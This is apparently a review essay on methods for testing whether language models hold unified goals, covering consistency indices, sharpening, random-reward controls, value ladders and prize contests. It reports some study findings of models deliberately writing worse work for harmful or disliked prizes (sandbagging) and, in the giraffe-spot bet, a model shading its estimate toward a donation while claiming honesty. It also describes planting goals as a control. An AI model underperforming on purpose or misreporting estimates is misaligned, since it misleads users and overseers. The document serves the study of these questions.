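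Suppose cheese costs $2 and bread $1 on Monday, the prices are reversed on Tuesday, and a shopper has $12 each day. She contradicts herself if, on each day, she could have bought the other day's basket and had money left over. This happens when she buys more than four of the six pieces of cheese she could afford on Monday and more than four of the six loaves she could afford on Tuesday. A random shopper meets each condition a third of the time, so she contradicts herself with probability 1/9 and passes the test 89% of the time. If ten such pairs of days were judged separately, she would pass every test 31% of the time.

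*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a standard measure of such contradictions, the critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, we multiply all the budgets by a common factor, and the index is the largest factor, up to 1, that removes the contradictions. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1, and the random shopper in the Monday and Tuesday test averages 0.98. Andrews cites a study in which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on budget tasks with two goods. He accepts that the study had enough power for its purposes, but expects tests with more goods and budgets to be more demanding.

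Tests that compare outcomes in pairs gain power quickly as the number of outcomes grows. If a coin decides every pair, the choices contain no cycle 75% of the time with three outcomes, 12% with five, and about once in ten million with ten. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* are more than enough to rule out random choice, but they do much less to rule out a chooser that has a trained model's knowledge or its narrowed outputs, so researchers need to build those choosers too.

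### Sharpening a base model

Researchers can control for narrowed outputs by sharpening a base model. The sharpened model keeps what it learned in pretraining but lacks what post-training teaches, such as the raters' ranking of outcomes and an assistant's manner. If its preferences contain as few cycles as the post-trained model's, narrowing is enough to explain the post-trained model's consistency.

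This is easy for a one-letter answer, because researchers can read the base model's probabilities for "A" and "B" and sharpen them directly. The method works even if the base model would rarely answer with a letter, and it leaves the majority choice unchanged.

Sharpening a response that includes reasoning is harder, because the power has to apply to the probability of the whole response. Suppose a model picks the kayak 40% of the time, always with the same reason, and picks the horse 60% of the time, with three different reasons that are each 20% likely. Sharpening only the choice with a power of 4 makes the horse 84% likely. Sharpening whole responses instead makes the kayak 84% likely, because 0.4⁴ is more than five times as large as three times 0.2⁴. Such a control can therefore reverse a majority choice even though the model has learned nothing new.

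Calculating the sharpened probabilities exactly would require summing over every possible response, so *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) approximates them. Its program writes a block of 192 tokens, then picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. The program is more likely to keep the new version if the base model gives it a higher probability. After ten such attempts, it writes the next block and repeats the process, which can also rewrite earlier blocks. With a power of 4, this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a method that targets the same distribution and runs 7 to 40 times faster.

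Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the experiment on newer models with a higher limit on response length. The table shows the share of problems solved on a single attempt. MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems easier than AIME's.

| Study | Model and test | Base model | Sharpened | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
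| Karan and Du | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Karan and Du | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |

Sharpening accounts for nearly all of reinforcement learning's effect in the first study but very little of it in the second. Part of the difference comes from the starting point. Zhang and colleagues sampled their base model at a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens it, whereas Karan and Du started from an unsharpened model. Lowering the temperature alone had raised that model's score on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 69.0%. The sampler also performed poorly on the long responses that AIME problems need. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and more responses ended in repetition.

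Zhang and colleagues then looked for what reinforcement learning had added. They let the base model write each response but inserted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement on 120 AIME problems. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% alone.

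The gap between a sharpened base model and a trained one can therefore come from something as minor as an opening word. In a preference study, such a gap would show that narrowing is not the whole explanation, but researchers would still have to rule out learned formats and rankings before attributing it to a goal. Neither study tested preferences. The closest test is Karan and Du's, which used 805 general requests, such as recommendations and movie reviews. The sharpened Qwen2.5-7B scored 8.6, compared with 7.1 for the base model and 7.6 after reinforcement learning on math, but this score measures how often another model prefers the answers, not what Qwen prefers.

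### Rewards that carry no information

A trained control goes through reinforcement learning with the same prompts, number of updates and settings as the normally trained model, but a coin toss decides each reward. The control keeps the side effects of training, such as random drift and familiarity with the prompt format, but removes information about which answers people want. If its preferences become as consistent as the normally trained model's, the content of the reward did not cause the increase in consistency.

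Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. They attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability and can strengthen habits the model already has. One such habit was reasoning by writing code without running it, which grew from 65% to over 90% of responses.

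Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. In their version of the experiment, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved when they turned it off. They did find that entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. For a choice between two options, their analysis predicts that an unclipped update with random rewards narrows the choice on average if the more likely option has a probability below about 82%, and widens it otherwise. A random-reward control therefore has to copy the clipping settings of the real training run, since an unclipped control could make strong preferences look weaker.

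Researchers can also reward confidence regardless of correctness. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models higher rewards for responses with lower average entropy. This control isolates narrowing more directly than random rewards do, because it pushes the model toward outputs it already tends to produce.

The method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH-500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME. To check that the models were not just learning to format their answers, Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained them with a reward for correct formatting alone. The formatting reward gave 77.4% on MATH-500 and 15.6% on AIME, and random rewards gave the same scores. Training on confidence also raised Llama 3.1's score on GPQA from 20.6% to 33.2%, compared with 28.2% for the formatting reward.

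However, on every benchmark except GSM8K, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same problems, though without showing them the answers. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B's score rose from 38.1% to 49.2%, but none of the five other models gained more than 1.1 points. A preference study should train its control on different questions from those in the test. Otherwise, it may measure only how well a model settles on answers to questions it has practiced.

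Rewarding confidence can also make a model's output collapse. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes a model that ended up producing the same character whatever the prompt. A model that always answered "A" would look indifferent between all options once researchers pooled the two option orders. Researchers should check for this collapse before treating a low score as evidence against the narrowing explanation.

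Training with uninformative rewards cannot rule out a goal that the model acquired in pretraining. If a base model already had a unified goal but rarely expressed it, any training that strengthened its existing tendencies might bring that goal out. If consistency rises under random rewards, the reward did not teach the preferences, but they might still have come from pretraining, either as a ranking or as a goal.

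### Whether the gains are special to Qwen

Shao and colleagues report that random rewards often fail to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2. If random rewards help only one model family, results from a control built from that family may not generalize well to others.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 problems during training. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On a newer benchmark, both rates were 0%. On new arithmetic problems that Wu and colleagues generated, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. They found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat format. Much of the apparent gain from training therefore only brought the models back to their scores without that format. Chandak, Goel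 and Prabhu also question the baseline scores reported in *Spurious Rewards* and related papers.

Memorization could also have helped the sharpened base model in Karan and Du's study, which used the same Qwen model and MATH-500. The model assigns very high probability to a solution it has memorized, so sharpening would favor that solution. Memorization is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because sharpening also raised the MATH-500 score of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, from 40.0% to 50.8%.

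Chen, Li and colleagues think a model's strength matters more than its family. If most of a model's attempts are correct, random rewards reinforce few wrong ones, so training does less damage. A stronger version of Llama 3.1, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, improved with random rewards, while a smaller Qwen math model did not. But they tested on MATH-500, which the Llama model or DeepSeek-R1 may also have seen in training.

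Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using newly generated word problems and checkpoints of OLMo 2. They compared a checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining with one from just after the developers switched to more carefully selected text. They trained each model 16 times on the same responses with the same random rewards. When trained on responses written by the earlier model, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When trained on the later model's responses, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points. Because both models received the same rewards for the same text, the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward cannot explain the difference.

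The later model's best run went from 13.5% to 80%, far above its average. Random rewards seem to produce very large gains in a few runs and ordinary results in most, which would also fit the unstable training that Wu and colleagues saw on clean problems. The effect is therefore not unique to Qwen, but it depends heavily on the starting model and on chance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and leaves the explanation open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Anyone who uses random rewards as a control for preferences should train several model families many times each and report the average, since one lucky run could make the control look much stronger than it is.

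Mao and colleagues also found a problem for matched-capability comparisons. Two OLMo checkpoints both started at 3.5% accuracy, but after the same training with correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. Equal scores before post-training don't guarantee that two models will respond to it similarly.

### Keeping outputs varied

Researchers can also remove the narrowing from a normally trained model, rather than add it to a model without a goal. They train two copies of a model with the same rewards, but give one an entropy bonus whenever its entropy drops below a set floor. If preference consistency rises equally in both copies, narrowing did not cause the rise.

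Researchers need to decide where to measure entropy. In a thousand-token response, the letter that states the preference counts for only a thousandth of the average entropy, so the model could keep its reasoning varied and still always answer "B". But requiring a minimum entropy on the answer would limit how consistent the model could appear. If the choice between two letters must have at least 0.5 nats of entropy, the model can choose its favorite at most 80% of the time, and even a model with a perfect ranking would produce cycles in at least 16% of triples. It is better to set the minimum on the reasoning, sample many answers and compare the majority choices.

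Researchers can control for narrow training data by also training a copy of the model on broader data. For example, they could train one copy on examples from two teacher models and another on the same number of examples from twenty. If the second copy is less consistent, some of the first copy's consistency probably came from its narrower data. The first copy could still have a goal, because it might have learned one that its two teachers shared.

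*Scaling Up RL* shows that both measures are practical, although it was not designed as a control. The researchers trained a model on about 136,000 problems in math, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with several safeguards against falling entropy. The model improved by 14.7 percentage points on math and 54.8 on logic puzzles. But it had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 before this training, and the researchers introduced the broad data and the safeguards together. The study did not test preferences, so it is unclear how either measure would affect them.

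### Planting a goal

A low score on a test for unified goals is informative only if a model with such a goal would score high. Researchers can check this by training a model to have one. For example, they could fine-tune it to save money in twenty kinds of decision, such as booking travel and hiring plumbers, and hold out ten other kinds for testing.

Researchers should also train a second copy on the same number of examples, rewarding the cheap option in ten kinds of decision and the quick option in the other ten. Both copies go through the same narrowing, and both could have almost no cycles within any one kind of decision. But only the first copy's training gives a reason to expect it to choose the cheap option consistently in the ten kinds that neither has practiced. A test that gives both copies the same score cannot detect unification.

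Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a unified goal, and their test wrongly reports a goal in 5% of models without one. If the test detects 90% of planted goals, a negative result lowers their estimate to about 1%. If it detects only 30%, the same result lowers their estimate only to about 8%.

These percentages apply only as far as planted goals resemble goals that form by themselves. A goal that developers teach through thousands of clear examples may be much easier to detect. Planting can also fail, as when Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing system to reach a coin and it learned to go right instead. Even an explicit instruction may fail to install the intended priorities, as it did for some of the models that Yamin and colleagues told which costs to use. Researchers should therefore vary how many kinds of decision the training covers and find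 the weakest version of the goal that the test can still detect.

### Training for consistency

Developers could also raise consistency scores directly. Andrews proposes giving a model artificial choice problems and penalizing it in training for answers that contradict each other, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. For purchases, the penalty could be one minus the cost efficiency index. For beliefs, it could be the amount a bettor could win for certain against the model's stated probabilities. A model that gives a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain would lose five cents per dollar staked whatever the weather.

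The purchase penalty is based on a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. A finite set of purchases is free of contradictions if and only if some utility function explains all of them. The theorem does not specify which function, and Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible objectives.

He also suggests checking consistency separately for each role and each context, such as groceries or retirement savings. A model could then reach a penalty of zero without having a single priority, by putting price first when it buys groceries and speed first when it plans its time. A model trained this way would be a good control because it would be highly consistent within each context but have no reason to have a unified goal. If it passed a test for unified goals, the test would be measuring consistency alone.

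Andrews suggests wording the same problem in several ways and penalizing contradictions between a model's answers. This would also train models to pass robustness checks like those in *Utility Engineering*. If developers adopted such penalties in ordinary training, consistency scores would become much harder to interpret. Andrews reports no training run, but he cites evidence that training can improve consistency without targeting it. In one study, reinforcement learning on forecast accuracy also reduced contradictions between forecasts.

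### A study with invented scores

Researchers have mostly run these controls on questions with correct answers. The experiments with sharpened base models used math, code, science questions and general requests, and those with random or confidence-only rewards used math and science. None of these experiments tested models' preferences. Studies of training data come closer. Karouzos, Bhatia and their colleagues measured how models answer contested questions, but did not test whether the answers fit a single ranking. Random choice, which has a 25% cycle rate, is the only baseline preference tests already have.

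Suppose a team tests all the controls on the choice between money and speed in many situations. It reads each model's probabilities directly, so limited sampling does not affect the results. It sharpens the base model with a power of 4, which gives it the same average confidence as the post-trained model. The last column shows how often a model's majority choices in two different situations favor the same thing. **All the scores in this table are invented.**

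| Chooser | Confidence | Cycle rate | Agreement across situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 25.0% | 50% |
| Base model | 70% | 21.6% | 60% |
| Base model, sharpened | 97% | 6.7% | 60% |
| Random rewards, average of 16 runs | 85% | 15.2% | 60% |
| Ordinary post-training | 97% | 4.0% | 66% |
| Ordinary rewards with an entropy floor | 72% | 20.4% | 66% |
| Planted goal of saving money | 97% | 3.2% | 94% |
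| Planted separate habits | 97% | 3.2% | 50% |

Post-training lowers the cycle rate by 17.6 percentage points, and sharpening the base model lowers it by 14.9, or 85% as much. The remaining 2.7 points come from changes in the model's majority choices, 4% of which were circular before post-training and 1% after. A researcher who compared only the first and last checkpoints would attribute the whole drop to emerging values.

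Agreement across situations rises by 6 points after ordinary post-training but stays at 60% with random rewards, so the content of the reward probably caused the increase. The model with the entropy floor shows the same increase, although its cycle rate is almost as high as the base model's. The cycle rate therefore doesn't reflect a real change in that model, and in the others it mostly measures narrowing. It is also the same for the planted goal and the planted separate habits, which differ by 44 points in agreement.

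The post-trained model is much closer to the base model than to the model with the planted goal, so the team would conclude that its priorities had shifted slightly. The team would also have to check that the shift was larger than chance would explain. With 200 independent comparisons per model, the standard error of the 6-point difference is 4.8 points, so the difference could easily be noise. With 1,000 comparisons per model, the standard error falls to 2.2 points.

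To study scale, the team would repeat the whole table at each model size, choosing a new power for each size to match the post-trained model's confidence. If larger models narrow more during post-training, the sharpened base models would also become more consistent as size increases. Only the part of the trend that the sharpened models didn't reproduce would need another explanation.

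## Testing preferences on new cases and on effort

Someone who has memorized a ranking of 500 outcomes can repeat it without wanting any of them. If the ranking came from an aim, that aim should also determine choices about outcomes not on the list and affect how hard the person works. In 2026, two teams tested language models for these effects. One team changed the outcomes in small steps and checked whether the models' choices changed accordingly. The other offered models outcomes they had ranked highly as prizes for good writing.

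### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Philosophers have argued that a utility function is easy to fit to a set of choices, so a good fit shows little. In *Incoherent Values?*, Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar therefore look at how preferences extend to new options. Someone who would rather have a kayak than a horse should also take a better kayak over that horse. If she takes the horse, and prefers the better kayak to the plain one, her choices form a cycle.

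The team started from the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 name the feature that makes each one worth choosing. The model then wrote three weaker and three stronger versions, such as a poor generator and an excellent one, to form a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. The team left out sums of money, which differ only in amount; policies that either happen or don't; and changes with no agreed better direction, such as growth in the number of Hindus.

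They compared every step of 100 ladders with 30 fixed statements on other subjects. They ran each comparison 20 times, ten in each order, at a temperature of zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next. For example, win rates of 0%, 0%, 50%, 50%, 100%, 100% and 100% pass, but a curve that drops from 100% on the fifth step to 50% on the sixth fails.

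Sampling at zero temperature removes the effect of sharpening, at least for models that answer without reasoning. Two models with the same majority choices get the same score even if post-training made one of them far more confident.

GPT-5.4 Nano, Mini and Standard, from smallest to largest, passed on 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% of curves without reasoning, and on 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6% with it. Mini did best both times. Two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Ministral with 3 billion, passed on 60.0% and 58.2% without reasoning, about as often as GPT-5.4 Standard did with reasoning.

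Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not grow with scale. They suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, may make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this. The lack of growth with scale also counts somewhat against the view that larger models simply read more carefully, because careful reading should help on ladders as well.

The pass rule magnifies small differences between models because a curve has six places where it could fall. If falls are independent and equally likely at each place, a 4.8% chance per place gives Mini's score of 74.3% with reasoning, and an 8.5% chance gives Standard's 58.6%.

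### How a flat curve passes

A program that always answers "A" gets a perfect score on the ladders, because pooling the two orders gives it a 50% win rate on every step and a flat curve never falls. Programs that always or never pick the ladder outcome also score perfectly, with flat curves at 100% and 0%. An alphabetical chooser passes whenever all seven versions begin with the same words and the fixed statement begins differently. A chooser that tosses a coin once per pair and keeps the result passes on only 8 of the 128 possible curves, or 6.25%.

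A flat curve can be sensible. Even a poor generator is better than an asteroid impact, so a reasonable chooser picks the generator at every step. The curve shows that the two outcomes are far apart in value, but not whether the chooser cares how good the generator is.

Ajayi and colleagues ran two checks on whether the steps affect choices at all. One, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, tests for a rising trend by comparing trials from different steps and counting how often the model chose the ladder outcome on the higher step but not on the lower one. If this happens much more often than expected by chance, the rise in the curve is statistically significant.

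For the other check, the team fitted a formula for each ladder that predicts choices from the step and the fixed statement. They fitted it on 80% of the step-and-statement pairs and scored its predictions on the rest. They then repeated the procedure 200 times with shuffled step labels. If the real labels predict no better than shuffled ones, the steps made no difference.

The program that always answers "A" fails both checks, while real models usually pass the second. Across 16 setups, the formula scored higher with real labels than with shuffled ones on 95.1% of ladders. The score is the chance that the formula rates a random win as more likely than a random loss. It averaged 0.918 with real labels and 0.664 with shuffled ones.

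The shuffling check pools all 30 fixed statements, so it cannot pick out individual flat curves. A ladder could pass because its steps matter against a few statements, even if they make no difference against the others. A program stuck at 0% or 100% would not fail the check either, because its choices leave nothing to predict and the team excluded such cases, which removed three combinations of model and ladder.

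The trend test does assess each curve separately, but the team reports its results next to the main score without combining the two. With reasoning, 80.1% of Opus 4.6's curves never fall and 58.0% rise significantly, so between 38.1% (80.1 + 58.0 − 100) and 58.0% of the curves do both.

| Model | Never falls | Rises significantly | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% | 38.1–58.0% |
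| GLM-4.5, no reasoning | 79.5% | 79.1% | 58.6–79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% | 11.4–25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning | 58.2% | 76.8% | 35.0–58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 54.1% | 82.3% | 36.4–54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 74.3% | 70.0% | 44.3–70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard, no reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% | 18.5–41.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard, reasoning | 58.6% | 66.3% | 24.9–58.6% |

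Opus 4.6 has the highest main score of all the models but the lowest rate of rising curves. At least 22.1% of its curves never fall but don't rise significantly, so they must be flat or nearly flat. GLM-4.5, an open model from Z.ai, scores higher than Opus 4.6 on the combined measure even if we take the lowest possible figure for GLM-4.5 and the highest for Opus 4.6.

The benefit of reasoning also becomes less certain. Reasoning raised the main score of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered their share of rising curves. Nano is the only one for which the figures show for certain that curves that rise and never fall became more common. GLM-4.5's main score fell with reasoning, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

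The largest gap in the study is between two versions of GLM-4.5. The base model passed on 10.1% of curves and the post-trained model on 79.5%. This gap may be weaker evidence that post-training creates coherent values than it appears, because the team scored the base model by its probabilities. If they kept these as decimals, a drop from 41.2% to 40.9% would fail a whole curve, while the same drop would not show up in a post-trained model that gives the same letter ten times in a row.

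The base model's other results fit this explanation, since 87.4% of its curves rose significantly. According to an appendix, however, the model's trend is strong but runs in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Researchers could make the comparison fair by converting the base model's probabilities into a firm "A" or "B" for each order.

### Models as judges of what is better

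Models also did most of the quality control. People reviewed the ladders and marked 35 for revision, but GPT-5.5 decided which of the 146 candidates stayed. A ladder could stay only if GPT-5.5 chose the higher step in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put all seven versions in exactly the right order. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each step changed only the intended feature. On that test, 9 ladders clearly passed, 22 clearly failed and 115 were inconclusive, and the team kept the inconclusive ones. Some ladders may therefore change several things at once, and a fall in the curve could be a reasonable response to one of the other changes.

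The best evidence for the ladders is that the tested models agreed with their order. When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning did so 99.4% of the time. Even if all of GPT-5.4's mistakes were between neighboring steps, it got only about 2.1% of those comparisons wrong, well below the 8.5% chance of a fall that its main score implies. Its inconsistency is therefore real, since it usually chooses the better of two generators when comparing them directly, yet is sometimes more likely to choose the worse one over a fixed statement.

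The agreed order also makes unintended goals harder to find. A model with a consistent but unusual aim, such as opposing economic growth, would prefer the lower steps of some ladders, so its curves would fall and it would look incoherent on the main score. The direct comparisons would expose such a model, so researchers should read the two results together.

Ajayi and colleagues also found that, without reasoning, models passed 68% of curves about life and species but only 40% about religion and 38% about personal freedom. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. That is plausible, but the set contains four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion, so the differences may come from a few badly written statements.

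### Preferred outcomes as prizes

A model can rank better and worse generators correctly because it knows what people want from a generator. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's ranking also affects its work. They fitted a separate ranking for each of seven models, then had the models write essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and English translations of Chinese passages. Each prompt described a contest and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

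The models wrote 8,400 pairs of entries in total. The two prompts in each pair differed only in the prize, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking for one entry and the bottom third for the other. Many of the top outcomes saved 60 or 1,000 lives, while many of the bottom ones saved a single life. Three smaller models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then compared the entries in each pair without seeing the prizes, and a majority vote decided the result.

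The researchers ran other comparisons to check that writing quality could change and that the judges would notice. The table leaves out ties.

| Comparison | How often the first prompt won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| High-ranked prize against the ordinary prompt from the effort test | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Urging maximum effort against the ordinary prompt | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
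| Calling the model "world-class" against calling it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred prizes made no detectable difference. Urging effort helped a great deal, with a significant gain in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Urging also made the essays and reports longer, and the judges tended to favor longer texts. But even after the researchers adjusted for word count, urged essays had deeper arguments and urged translations were more fluent.

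None of the 28 combinations showed a significant gain from preferred prizes, but this is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems. The judges tied on more than half the pairs, leaving about 138 decided pairs per combination. After correcting for 28 tests, a combination's gain would be significant only if the preferred prize won about 64% of the time. The pooled result is more informative because its interval rules out an average win rate above 53.6%.

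If preferences motivated the models, the win rate should also increase with the distance between the two prizes in a model's ranking. Zhou and Ackerman estimated the slope at 0.0040, with a 95% interval from −0.0123 to 0.0203, so it could easily be zero. In a second analysis, which adjusted for model, task and type of prize, the win rate rose by 0.7 percentage points per unit of utility, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.2. The gaps between prizes ranged from 0.31 to 4.23 units, so even at the top of that interval, the win rate would be only about 12.5 points higher for the widest gap than for the narrowest. That is less than half the effect of urging, but a modest effect remains possible.

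The 10% of pairs with the widest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%. Ackerman attributes this to political policies, where models seem to have written worse entries for the policies they ranked lowest rather than better entries for the ones they ranked highest.

Harmful prizes had a similar effect. The researchers chose causes that post-training had probably taught the models to reject, and removed outright refusals. The remaining entries were worse than those written for no prize, especially the grant abstracts, which won only 29.9% of the time. This looks like sandbagging, or deliberately poor work. The models could react to an outcome mentioned in the prompt, but because the harmful outcomes were the same for every model, the reaction is better evidence of an aversion learned in post-training than of a model's personal ranking.

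### Why the prizes might have failed

The models may already have been writing as well as they could, leaving no room for a prize to help. Zhou and Ackerman reply that urging the models easily beat the ordinary prompt, while high-ranked prizes did no better than it. This is convincing for the writing tasks, but not for the exams and coding problems they also tried. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, models solved 57.7% with a high-ranked prize, 59.5% with a low-ranked one and 57.3% with none. Ackerman reports that strong urging did not raise scores on such benchmarks either, so these results reveal little about motivation.

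A subtler version of the objection is that post-training may teach models to serve every request equally well, regardless of the consequences. A conscientious surgeon operates as carefully on a patient he dislikes as on a friend, though he may care very much which of them lives. The experiment shows that a high rank does not act as an incentive for these writing tasks, but the ranking could still influence other decisions.

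The models may also not have believed that an essay would save a thousand people. Ackerman answers that harmful prizes offered in the same kind of prompt did change the work, and that the models' reasoning showed belief in the scenario much more often than suspicion. But the harmful prizes are weak evidence of belief, because a model could have learned to hold back whenever a prompt mentions something terrible, real or not. The models' reasoning is better evidence, but most of the experiment ran with reasoning turned off. When the researchers turned it on for the essays, preferred prizes still didn't improve them.

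All seven models had been through post-training, so the experiment cannot show whether that stage broke a link between ranking and effort. Human writers try harder when they care about the result, and a base model might have learned that pattern from their text. Ackerman sees no reason to expect base models to act on their preferences more readily. Testing them would be difficult, because a base model may not respond to the contest as a participant. The test would still be worthwhile, because finding the link in a base model but not in a later checkpoint would show when in training it was lost.

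Other researchers have found similar gaps between models' stated preferences and their behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from standard one-shot choices and from strategic games. The one-shot choices suggested more concern for a partner's payoff and for the environment than the models showed in the games.

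### Evidence that models do work harder for some things

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, to rate their motivation for 1,305 small tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings were stable when repeated, with an average correlation of 0.88. They also correlated at 0.33 to 0.41 with another model's judgments of the quality of the finished work. When choosing between two tasks, a model tended to pick the one it had rated higher in a separate session.

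These correlations are hard to interpret because they compare different tasks. The models reported high motivation to explain code, which they can do well, and low motivation to count from one to a billion, which they cannot finish. Motivation also correlated at 0.80 with a combined measure of how capable and unafraid a model said it was. The motivation ratings may therefore partly be forecasts of how well the model will do, and good forecasts would match the results even if motivation had no effect. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the prize.

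In some experiments, Nahum and colleagues also kept the task the same and put a motivating or discouraging sentence before it. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference reliably lowered the quality of its work. But that sentence ended by saying there was no point in trying hard, which is close to an instruction. Encouraging sentences, including the promise of a $1,000 reward, raised the models' ratings but had mixed effects on their work. In four of the five models, a threat to take money away had a larger effect than a promise to pay it, much as it does with people. Since every model received the same threat, it may have worked by signaling that the task was important, not because the models wanted money.

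Tests of newer models give stronger contrary evidence. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told agents to send a small sum in bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error. They counted the attempts made by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 50 runs per recipient. All three made more attempts for some recipients than for others. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were most persistent when they chose the recipient, even compared with runs in which the researchers assigned them the recipients they tended to choose.

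The task is the same for every recipient, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result. But the researchers call the test exploratory, and they had to remove runs in which a model refused. A model that is slightly suspicious of a recipient may give up early for the same reason that another refuses outright. That reason would again be an aversion learned in post-training, which would fit both this result and the null result for preferred prizes.

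In their main experiments, Betley and colleagues asked models for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause or a bad one, depending on which side of a threshold the estimate fell. Most models' estimates shifted toward the good cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised its figure to 36 million, below the threshold of 40 million, while repeating that it was giving its honest estimate.

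The result may differ from the essay contest's because the tasks differ. Shading an estimate takes no extra skill, and the prompt shows which number brings the donation, while a contest entry has to be better than a rival the model cannot see. The bet also involves a good cause and a bad one, whereas most of the contest prizes were good things of different sizes.

In another of their experiments, models rated 100 leisure activities by their own tastes, then picked between pairs of them for a group of friends who wanted a random choice. With no tools, the ratings correlated with the picks at between 0.46 and 0.82, depending on the model. The correlation almost disappeared when the models had a tool that flipped a coin. Here a stated preference did influence a later choice that it should not have affected, but the models' ratings of how good each activity would be for the user predicted the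 picks almost as well. Betley and colleagues do not claim that any of these values govern behavior beyond the situations they tested.

### Passing both tests at every size

Researchers could run both experiments on a family of models and on successive checkpoints of the largest one. They would count only ladder curves that rise and never fall, and express the gain from preferred prizes as a share of the gain from urging, since models may differ in how much their work can improve. In the study by Zhou and Ackerman, that share is 1.2 points out of 26.8, or about 4%. If the ladder score and this share both rose with size and training, that would be better evidence of unified goals than a falling cycle rate, because sharpening alone gives no reason to expect a model to write better for one prize than for another.

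A capable model without a unified goal could still pass. It could climb the ladders because it has learned from text what people consider better. It could treat a prize that saves a thousand lives as a sign that the user cares a lot about the essay, and write accordingly. A larger model would probably be better at both.

To rule this out, researchers could look for prizes that two equally capable models rank in opposite orders. A general sense of what is important would lead both to work harder for the same prize. If each instead worked harder for the prize it had ranked higher, its own ranking would be the better explanation.

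Separate habits are harder to rule out because Zhou and Ackerman ranked each subject separately, so a model could pass in every subject without any aim that connects them. A stricter design would rank prizes from several subjects together and test whether the same prize raises effort in essays, programming and an agent's attempts to send money. Researchers could then fine-tune the model to change its preferences about animals in pairwise choices, without training it to write, and check whether its effort on all three tasks changes to match.

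Both experiments also need a model that ought to pass, such as one with a planted goal of saving money. Researchers could offer it prizes that would either cut a family's heating bills or double them. If its essays were equally good for both prizes, the contest could not detect even a goal that the researchers had planted.
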